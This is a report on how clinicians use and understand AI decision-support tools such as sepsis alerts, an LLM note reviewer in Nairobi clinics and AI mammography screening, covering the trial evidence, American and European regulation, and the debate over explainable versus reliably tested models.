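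In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. They set the threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
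|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites. But a doctor who moved from Oregon to Michigan would have to relearn what the scores mean, since a score of 20 would be well below the threshold in Oregon and above it in Michigan. She also couldn't use the AUC to judge how much to trust an alert. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, yet its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because fewer of its patients have sepsis.

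These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. Following Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. They also counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed at any time during the stay. When they counted only alerts followed by sepsis within four hours, it took between 24 and 69 scores above the threshold to find one case.

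As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model locally and to silence repeated alerts. Their study evaluated the model's predictions, so it does not show whether patients treated in these hospitals did better.

### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, also predicts sepsis from patients' records. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. With most other systems, clinicians respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them.

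TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This 38% can't be fairly compared directly with the Epic model's 12%, because the hospitals and the ways of deciding who had sepsis were different. Still, doctors who find sepsis in more than a third of alerts have a much better reason to check the next one.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. None of them fully understood the model. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert did, but it actually used combinations of signs learned from past patients. The clinicians were not much bothered by their limited understanding, and did not expect that knowing the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions. TREWS could show which findings had contributed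 most to an alert, but clinicians rarely had time to look.

Clinicians knew little about why TREWS gave a particular output, but they were interested in how developers had tested it and when it failed. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test the system, and whether those patients resembled his own. Clinicians learned how TREWS behaved by watching it with different kinds of patient, and they questioned its developers in training sessions.

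After clinicians gave feedback, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that a doctor examining the patient would find something to support it. This shortens the warning time, and an earlier alert might in principle save more lives, but a doctor who finds nothing wrong is likely to dismiss the alert and trust the next one less.

The interviews show why people used TREWS but not whether they used it correctly, since a doctor can evaluate an alert promptly and still reach the wrong conclusion. All 20 clinicians worked at one hospital and had previously put up with an alert they disliked, and people who developed the system co-wrote the study.

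Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before any antibiotic order. After adjustment for differences between the patients, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of nearly a fifth.

Patients did better when clinicians acted quickly on a correct alert, which is encouraging. But all of these patients were in hospitals that had TREWS, so the comparison does not show how many would have died without the system. Doctors may also have confirmed alerts faster on quiet shifts, or for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, and statistical adjustment may not remove such differences.

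TREWS has since become a commercial product. Bayesian Health (2026), the company founded by the leader of the Johns Hopkins team, announced in May that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats Johns Hopkins's statement that the tool has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. The published comparison of fast and slow responses supports only a much weaker claim. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had approved an extra payment to hospitals that use the tool.

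### An LLM in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians see a wide range of complaints and often have no specialist nearby. With OpenAI, it tested AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes during visits. The tool showed a green light if it found no problem, a yellow light for advice clinicians could choose to read, and a red light for a possible safety problem they had to look at before continuing. Clinicians could still reject the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the results.

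The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used AI Consult and others worked without it. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a sample of visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. These figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the tool, so a clinic with fewer errors would gain less from using it.

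Clinicians did not automatically act on the red warnings. At the start of the study, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with the last warning still red, with little difference between clinicians who had AI Consult and a comparison group for whom it ran hidden in the background. Penda then had colleagues promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and tracked how they used it. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians had received more support in using the tool by then, but the model had not become easier to understand.

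Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes. This benefit of long-term use cannot show up in a single session with six vignettes.

At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many primary care patients recover whatever the doctor does, so even a real reduction in errors might have little effect on this measure. The reviewers also judged care from written records. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can therefore make care look better than it was, although incomplete notes can cause errors too.

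Some clinicians may have changed sound decisions in response to wrong warnings, but the study did not report responses to right and wrong warnings separately. The lower error rates make this unlikely to have been the main effect, though they don't show how often it happened. A clinician in a busy clinic might well give in to a wrong red light to get to the next patient.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

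The best evidence that AI can help without explaining each output comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score and, on higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

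| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI workflow found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's results on cancers found between screenings, mainly to test whether the new workflow was at least as safe as the old one. These cancers matter because they tend to be more dangerous and include those that radiologists missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the claim that the AI workflow is no worse by this measure, but does not establish whether it is better.

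Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have harmed the women, and the trial has not shown that using AI reduces deaths. The radiologists could also check the marks themselves, even without knowing why the software had flagged a spot. The trial compared two complete workflows, so it cannot show whether adding explanations would have made the AI workflow better or worse.

Even so, the result matters for the argument that clinicians need to understand each output. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. In the Swedish trial, radiologists saw outputs from an accurate system, and false alarms hardly rose. The workflow also included a preset rule that sent the examinations with the highest risk scores to two readers, so radiologists did not have to work out from a score whether a second opinion was worthwhile. Their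 task was to read the images, as they had been trained to do.

The Swedish result is a good model for other screening programmes but a weaker one for emergency care. A mammogram stays the same while a second radiologist reads it, whereas a patient with possible sepsis may get worse within hours, so a doctor has to decide whether to treat before she can be certain.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

Several of the clinicians interviewed by Henry and colleagues worried that people would come to rely on automated systems and lose their abilities. One had already seen colleagues stop assessing patients and follow a tool's instructions instead.

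Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it in some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

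Before their centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The obvious explanation is that doctors had become used to waiting for the AI's marks and were searching less carefully.

Other explanations are possible because the study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also became much busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and hurried or tired doctors find fewer adenomas. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period. That difference could be due to chance, but if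 AI normally helps, it may mean that something else had changed at the centres.

Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. She may instead have lost the habit of searching carefully, which she could recover once she knew the AI would be off for good. A stronger study would follow centres with and without AI over the same period and test each doctor on the same recorded colonoscopies at the start and end. Until such studies confirm the result, it justifies monitoring doctors' unaided performance but not withdrawing the AI.

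A loss of skill would matter because clinicians need their own skill to override an AI. Suppose an AI marks 90% of the growths in a group of patients, and a doctor finds 80% of the growths it leaves unmarked. Together they miss two in every 100. If the doctor's skill declines and she finds only 60% of the unmarked growths, they miss four, twice as many. They still find 96%, so the clinic's results look excellent and nobody has reason to investigate.

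A doctor who no longer trusts her own reading of a growth also has little reason to reject a wrong mark from the AI. By the earlier rule for disagreements, she would even be right to defer more as her accuracy fell. She would then practise less and might become less accurate still. An explanation alone cannot stop this, because she needs the same skill to judge the explanation.

In the Nairobi study, by contrast, clinicians seemed to make fewer mistakes even before the AI commented. The order of work may explain the difference. AI Consult reviewed decisions clinicians had already written down, so they kept practising, whereas the colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still searching. This is a guess from two very different studies, but hospitals could take the inexpensive precaution of having clinicians do some of their work without AI and recording the results.

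### What clinicians say they need

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two real patients, the prototype gave two lists of the three factors that had supposedly contributed most to the warning, each produced by a different explanation method. The methods disagreed. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method did not list that sign.

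At most one of these lists could have explained the warning well, but the disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much, and they cared more about whether the warning was accurate. One senior nurse said she would take any warning seriously and look for the cause herself, even if the explanation was poor. Twelve of the 14 clinicians saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew.

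On this view, an explanation only has to help a clinician decide what to check first, not justify the output. Participants thought that junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff, and that complex decisions would need them more than simple ones such as assigning a bed. They also expected explanations to matter less once they had seen a tool perform well over time, which matches what the TREWS users described.

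Ten participants wanted explanations to show trends they could act on, such as a rising respiratory rate. They had little use for facts such as a long hospital stay, which every intensive care nurse already knows is a risk. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to see how certain the prediction was.

None of the participants had used an AI tool of this kind at work, so they were predicting what they would need. Eleven had used simpler computerised scores, and three still charted observations on paper. More importantly, every warning they saw was correct. The interviews show that clinicians can tolerate a bad explanation of a correct output, but they do not show how a plausible explanation of a wrong output would affect them. Experiments on that question have had discouraging results.

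Some of what clinicians want could also make over-reliance worse. Twelve of the 14 said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their thinking. But a doctor learns most from an alert when it points to something she has not considered. If she accepts only explanations that match her first impression, she will dismiss alerts that could have corrected it.

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found a stronger wish for explanations among psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists tried a model that uses a patient's questionnaires to suggest which of four treatments would fit. They valued seeing the model's uncertainty and the answers that counted for and against each suggestion. Their work is slower than intensive care, and they can compare the listed answers with the questionnaire and then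 ask about them in the interview that follows. Even so, they trusted the model only for low-risk tasks such as this first screening, and they asked for continuing data on how well it performed.

A hospital could meet that last request fairly easily for many tools. For example, it could send the ward a monthly note listing how many alerts the system raised, how many were right, and which patients with sepsis it missed. The figures would have to come from the hospital's own patients.

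## What do current rules require clinicians to be able to understand?

The clinicians who used TREWS wanted to know how well it performed and on which patients. Rules in the United States and Europe require developers to supply this kind of information, and some also require the reasons behind each output. These duties fall mostly on developers and hospitals, and clinicians do not have to show any understanding of a tool before they use it.

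### When American law treats decision support as a device

The FDA regulates some software as medical devices. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet all four criteria below. The examples come from *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA's guidance dated 29 January 2026 on how it interprets the law.

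| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor | Uses a potassium level from the record | Measures an ECG trace |
| It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines | Uses symptoms, age and discharge summaries | Draws on sources that nobody can verify |
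| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatments for atrial fibrillation | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to use |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations | Matches a kidney patient's record to named guidelines | Sounds an alarm for sepsis |

Tools that mark mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of moles are devices under the image criterion alone, no matter how good their explanations are. The criterion also covers some tools that use only numbers. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. Software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings is therefore a device.

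Read strictly, the criterion about recommendations would exclude most risk scores from the exemption, because FDA thinks exempt software should offer a clinician options rather than a specific output, such as a score or a single diagnosis. Under the new guidance, however, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can apply to a tool that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the tool predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

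Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it is regulated as a device. Its developer has to meet the device requirements that apply, which may include FDA clearance before sale. Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor reached the market this way. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may satisfy the law by a method other than the one FDA recommends.

FDA can ask a device's developer for evidence of safety before clinicians use it. The exemption instead relies on clinicians to check each recommendation themselves, so the safe use of exempt software depends heavily on whether they can.

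### What a clinician should be able to review

By law, software is exempt only if it is intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. To meet this fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients, and that they list the inputs, how to obtain them and what quality of data the software needs.

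Developers should then describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the patients studied resemble her own. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing, corrupted or unexpected values. FDA wants the most useful information to come first, with more detail available on request. It expects an adequate description even if the software is complex or proprietary.

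These recommendations would have helped with the pneumonia model, because the emergency doctor would have learned that all its data came from patients in hospital.

The list does not explicitly include a definition of the event that a score predicts, although a good description of the validation studies would give one. As with the pneumonia and sepsis models, a clinician could know the method, the inputs and the AUC and still misread the score because she did not know exactly what it predicted.

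### The kidney-disease example

FDA illustrates the fourth criterion with software for patients with end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys have almost stopped working. The software takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record and gives the clinician a list of treatment options based on practice guidelines.

The developer states the intended use clearly. The decision is not urgent, and the developer can expect the clinician to have the time and training to understand the guidelines. The software identifies its inputs and sets data quality requirements so that it can extract the right information from the record. The labelling describes how the developer built and tested the algorithm and names the guidelines, which contain information about the studies behind them.

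The output shows the clinician how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment and whether any expected input was missing from the record. If the software lists a treatment because of a laboratory result from before the patient's last illness, she can find the result in the record, compare it with the guideline and reject the treatment.

This works because the software applies rules that already exist outside it. It calculates its output by matching the patient to the guideline, so an explanation that describes the match is faithful to the calculation, and the clinician can check it against a document she may already know. She would have no such document for checking a neural network that had learned from past patients which treatment tends to work.

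Another of FDA's examples comes closer to that case. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the written mammography report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and described its purpose, users and outputs. The software still fails the fourth criterion because the developer did not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, gave no details about whether the development and validation data were independent, and did not show which variables most influenced the recommendations.

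The developer could presumably fix these problems by publishing the missing details and listing the most influential variables with each output. But such lists can mislead, as the conflicting lists in the Australian intensive care prototype showed. FDA recommends showing how the logic applied to the patient, but it does not recommend any particular test of whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model produced its output.

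LLMs make this harder. None of FDA's examples involves an LLM, but the guidance does cover software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. FDA does not intend to regulate such software as a device if the clinician reviews the result and the other conditions are met, even if the software gives only one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable. An LLM could do this job and write fluent reasons for each diagnosis. The experiments on LLM explanations give little reason to think that the LLM actually based its answer on those reasons, so a clinician who reviewed them carefully might not be reviewing the basis for the diagnosis.

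### Why urgent tools fail

The FDA defines automation bias much as researchers do, including errors of both commission and omission. It says the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. It concludes that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, no matter how much the developer discloses.

FDA's examples include a sepsis alert and software that uses a radiologist's report to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. TREWS users rarely had time to look at the reasons for an alert, which supports FDA's reasoning.

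The January 2026 revision kept this test. In the 2022 version of the guidance, urgency also counted against software under the criterion about recommendations. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explained in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency had removed urgency from that criterion but would still consider it under the fourth. Tools for urgent decisions therefore remain devices, even under the policy on single recommendations.

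FDA's rule is sensible in that somebody else should check the software beforehand if a clinician has no time to check an output. There is less reason to assume that a clinician with enough time and training will review the basis of a recommendation and catch its errors. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had both, and still did much worse when the advice contained errors.

### The information that record software had to carry

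A second American rule covered tools inside the electronic patient record. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to participate fully in a Medicare payment programme, so ONC's requirements affect most hospitals.

In its 2024 HTI-1 rule, ONC required certified software to support "source attributes" for predictive tools. These were standard items of information about how the developer had designed and tested a tool, and people in the field often called them a model card. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians that they would have access to information about how developers had tested a tool for fairness and validity, and that they were free to discuss it in public.

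Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they did so. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they had to make the summary available to anyone through a link, without preconditions, and review it every year. A limited group of users at each hospital could add to or revise the source attributes, for example to record the results of a local test.

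Such a rule could have helped with the Epic Sepsis Model, whose first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A pharmacist or data analyst who read a list of inputs before the hospital switched the model on might have noticed this at once, but a doctor looking at a score of 7 on a busy night probably would not have opened the list.

### HTI-5 removes the requirement

ONC published a further rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December 2026, it removes the source attributes and the risk management duties. National Law Review (2026) reports that developers no longer have to support the attributes or give users access to change them. ONC kept a requirement that clinicians be able to give feedback on tools that are based on published evidence, such as a reminder drawn from a guideline.

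HTI-5 is a general measure to cut regulation. ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and ultimately removed 14. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce burden, give developers and providers flexibility, and support innovation. National Law Review explains that, on decision support, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

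The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Other hospital and clinician commenters objected that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI would shift to buyers, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed the rule in general terms but was still studying the details.

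Commenters also warned that developers might sell removed functions back to hospitals as optional extras. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already, and that separate charges would at least make the price visible. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes developers will spend their savings on innovation instead of lowering their prices. A large hospital group may be able to write the old disclosures into its contracts, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably fewer staff who could test a model.

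The report that clinicians ignored the information is believable, since few doctors would read a technical sheet between patients. But it comes from the companies that had to pay for the sheets, and how often clinicians read the sheets is a poor measure of the sheets' value. A hospital committee may need to read a sheet only once, before it decides whether to buy a tool or where to set the alert threshold. If the committee rejects a bad sepsis model, every doctor in the hospital benefits without having to read the sheet.

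ONC could have kept the disclosures for hospitals and dropped the parts meant for display to clinicians. Legal 500 notes that a future ONC rule, HTI-6, could revisit AI oversight. In the meantime, National Law Review advises developers to check which duties they still have under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and FDA requirements.

FDA's guidance now matters more because it still gives developers who want the exemption a reason to describe their data and testing. But it is weaker than a common format, because two developers can satisfy it with descriptions that a hospital cannot easily compare.

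### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring understanding. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

Article 4, on AI literacy, took effect in February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to do what they could to give their staff enough knowledge of AI for the systems they used. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026 after negotiation, so a hospital should check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording.

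The other two articles apply only to high-risk systems. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the category includes much of what American law would exempt. European law has no general exception for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

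Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, though the article does not require every system to have such features. The information is meant for the hospital, as the deployer, so a provider could comply without it reaching the doctor on the ward.

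Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate, understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard or override it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives recommendations. Article 26 requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

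These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The rules may change again before then, because in December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the products to which Articles 13 and 14 apply directly.

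### Supplying information and testing understanding

A developer can satisfy most of these rules with documents and on-screen information. The American exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to do, and HTI-1 required certain information to be available. Neither depends on how many wrong outputs clinicians override. Article 14 goes further by requiring that people be able to interpret a system correctly, but a developer could try to show this in many ways, some of them easy.

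The experiments suggest that information alone is a weak safeguard. The radiologists in Agarwal's study were well informed about CheXpert by the standards of any of these rules, but on average using it didn't help them. The rules also encourage explanations, which have mostly made clinicians more likely to follow outputs whether they are right or wrong.

Knowing about automation bias may not protect clinicians either. A warning in a device's instructions would prepare them far less than the course in Qazi's trial did.

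The rules also address over-reliance more than under-reliance. FDA's guidance and Article 14 both mention automation bias, but neither has a matching term for rejecting correct advice. A developer could meet FDA's fourth criterion with a tool whose good recommendations clinicians nearly always dismiss. Some clinicians would dismiss them for fear of liability, which better labelling would not remove.

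Usability testing could show whether clinicians understand what developers give them, but American rules require little of it. FDA mentions it in one sentence, suggesting that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check whether they meet the fourth criterion. ONC's certification programme used to require developers to test the usability of certain functions in their finished software and report the results. National Law Review reports that under HTI-5 they only have to attest that they follow the remaining design requirements. European device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking account of users' knowledge and training, but this is a broader duty than testing how clinicians handle wrong advice.

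The content of a test matters as much as whether a rule requires one. If a developer tests whether clinicians can find and repeat the list of inputs, they may all pass and still follow the AI's next wrong recommendation. A better test would include wrong outputs and measure clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right (*p*) and when it is wrong (*q*).

Such a test can be small. Suppose 15 clinicians each judge 20 cases, four of them with wrong advice, which gives 60 chances to resist an error. If they reach the right answer in 24 of these, *q* is 40%, with a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. That is too imprecise to choose between two similar displays, but would be enough to show that clinicians miss many of the errors they are legally expected to catch. The developer would need a comparison group without AI to find out how many of those cases the clinicians would have got wrong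 anyway.

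## Must clinicians understand the mechanism if the tool is well tested?

Clinicians often miss wrong outputs even when they have explanations, training and good documentation. Some philosophers and doctors conclude that hospitals should stop asking clinicians to understand how a system works and instead make sure that it works. Others think a clinician should not act on reasoning she cannot follow. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study of cardiovascular staff, starts from the premise that health professionals must be able to understand and verify the logic behind a prediction.

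### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) used this feature of medicine to defend opaque AI. *“Just” accuracy?* summarizes him as arguing that medical knowledge is full of gaps, and that physicians often cannot explain why a treatment works, but that this does not affect their practice or what their patients are entitled to. On this view, proven accuracy matters most for AI.

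Explanations that sound right have also done harm. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with extensive operations because they reasoned that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed they were wrong.

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe a similar mistake from the early years of X-rays. Doctors investigating sudden infant deaths believed that an enlarged thymus, a gland in the chest, was blocking babies' airways, so they used radiation to shrink it. They had learned what size was normal from dissected infants. But those infants came from poor families, and disease and malnutrition had shrunk their glands. Thousands of patients received the radiation, which greatly raised their risk of thyroid and breast cancer.

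A trial could have exposed this error, which supports London's view. But a doctor could also have found it by asking which infants the standard was based on. That would have required knowledge of the data, not the mechanism. The same was true of the pneumonia model, which was accurate only for patients in hospital. Proven accuracy is therefore a good reason to use a system for the decision on which its accuracy was shown, but not for other decisions.

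### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A trial of a drug remains evidence about that drug for as long as the drug is made, but a trial of an AI system is evidence about one version, used with particular machines and patients. The system's accuracy can change even if its software does not. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. Software updates can also change the system, so hospitals need to record which version produced each output. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* includes this in its definition of accountability.

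Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs for another reason. They point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because a user has to know something about how a complex device works to control the ways it can fail. This is true, but it only supports requiring some knowledge of how the device works. A radiographer has to know that a moving patient blurs the image, but not how the software turns the detector's signal into a picture.

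The way doctors use lithium suggests much the same standard. They cannot fully explain its benefit, but they know that slightly too much is poisonous, so they test the patient's blood regularly. The equivalent for AI would be to check its outputs regularly against what happened to the hospital's own patients.

### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency cannot provide the assurance people want from it. Suppose a hospital adds software that explains a neural network's outputs with heatmaps. A doctor who relies on a heatmap assumes that the heatmap software describes the network correctly. To justify that assumption, she would have to inspect that software, which is also opaque.

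They propose "computational reliabilism" instead. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If software calculates chemotherapy doses, for example, she can rely on four kinds of evidence:

- The developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked that the results do not depend on a poor simplification in the model.
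- The software has a record of success or failure in use.
- Experts have judged it sound.

The argument is convincing for heatmaps, several of which were found to depend very little on the network they were meant to explain. It does not apply to a model that is simple enough to read, because such a model needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma also add transparency to their signs of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require transparency.

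They also deny that a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons for fear. But understanding the algorithm would not close the gap, because a doctor who could follow every step of the calculation would still have to weigh the infection against the side effects.

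Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of current explanation methods. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group thinks explanations can help people understand a system in general but not judge its output for one patient, because users often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition. The group would put rigorous validation first. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

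Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to images. If a heatmap marks a kidney, the doctor cannot know whether the system recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. A glucose level has a clear meaning, so the doctor can consider whether it is a sensible reason for a high score. This makes the explanation easier to check, but it may still not reflect how the system produced the score, as the Australian intensive care prototype showed.

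### Models that people can read

Rudin agrees with Durán and Jongsma that explanations added to a black box are unreliable, but she draws the opposite conclusion, that developers should build models people can understand directly. She argues that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

She calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. With data such as ages and test results, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods on the same data varied by at most 1%. Her team improved performance far more by reading the results to find and correct faults in the data. Cinà and colleagues give the medical example of a stroke model that was as accurate as the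 best machine-learning methods and as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

Readable models also tend to need fewer inputs. Rudin discusses COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending from more than 130 factors. If people enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain an error. With five factors, only about 5% would. Hospital software usually takes its inputs from the record instead of a form, but using more inputs will still mean more wrong entries.

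The case is weaker for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains and that readability is harder to define. She still thinks developers can build some forms of readability into image models without losing accuracy. She offers no readable substitute for an LLM.

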